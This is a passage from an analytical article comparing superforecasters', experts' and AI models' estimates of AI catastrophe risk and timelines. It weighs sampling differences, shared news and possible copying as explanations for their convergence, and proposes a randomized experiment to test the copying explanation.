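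Like the superforecasters in 2022, these models have a track record only on short-range questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as what would follow from an election result, among the harder types that AI has not yet been shown to do well. The four models also learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so together they provide less information than four independent forecasters would. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

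### Learning, shared news or different experts

Part of the narrowing since 2022 probably comes from asking different experts. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the panel's experts gave 5%. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the panel's experts gave only 10%, so their lower estimate can't come only from expecting slower progress. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, while the panel includes many economists and policy specialists who don't work on AI safety. The tournament's sample was small, though, and some specialists may have become less worried since.

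If superforecasters still gave the 2.1% they gave in 2022, replacing the tournament's experts with the panel's would halve the gap in log odds, even if nobody had changed their mind.

That can't explain what happened within the panel, because the impact question compared the same people's answers nine months apart. Shared news is a likely cause. Both groups raised their forecasts during a period of rapid AI progress, while the public, who presumably follow the subject less closely, hardly changed theirs.

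The experts' forecasts may also have influenced the superforecasters. The institute publishes each survey's results, so panellists can compare their answers with everyone else's. By spring 2026 the superforecasters' average on the impact scale was 7.89, almost the same as the experts' average the previous summer (7.86). If the superforecasters changed their answers because they had read the experts' forecasts, the agreement between the groups adds little evidence beyond those forecasts.

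But copying would not explain why superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on other questions, namely AGI, eight-hour software tasks and AI beating superforecasters on ForecastBench. Where there is evidence so far, it favours the earlier dates. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress more than experts did, so some of them have probably learned from that mistake.

The institute could test this by showing the experts' answers to only half the superforecasters, chosen at random, before asking a question again. If the half who weren't shown the answers changed their forecasts just as much, the superforecasters' agreement with the experts would be worth more as a second opinion. The question about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress would be the most useful one to repeat.
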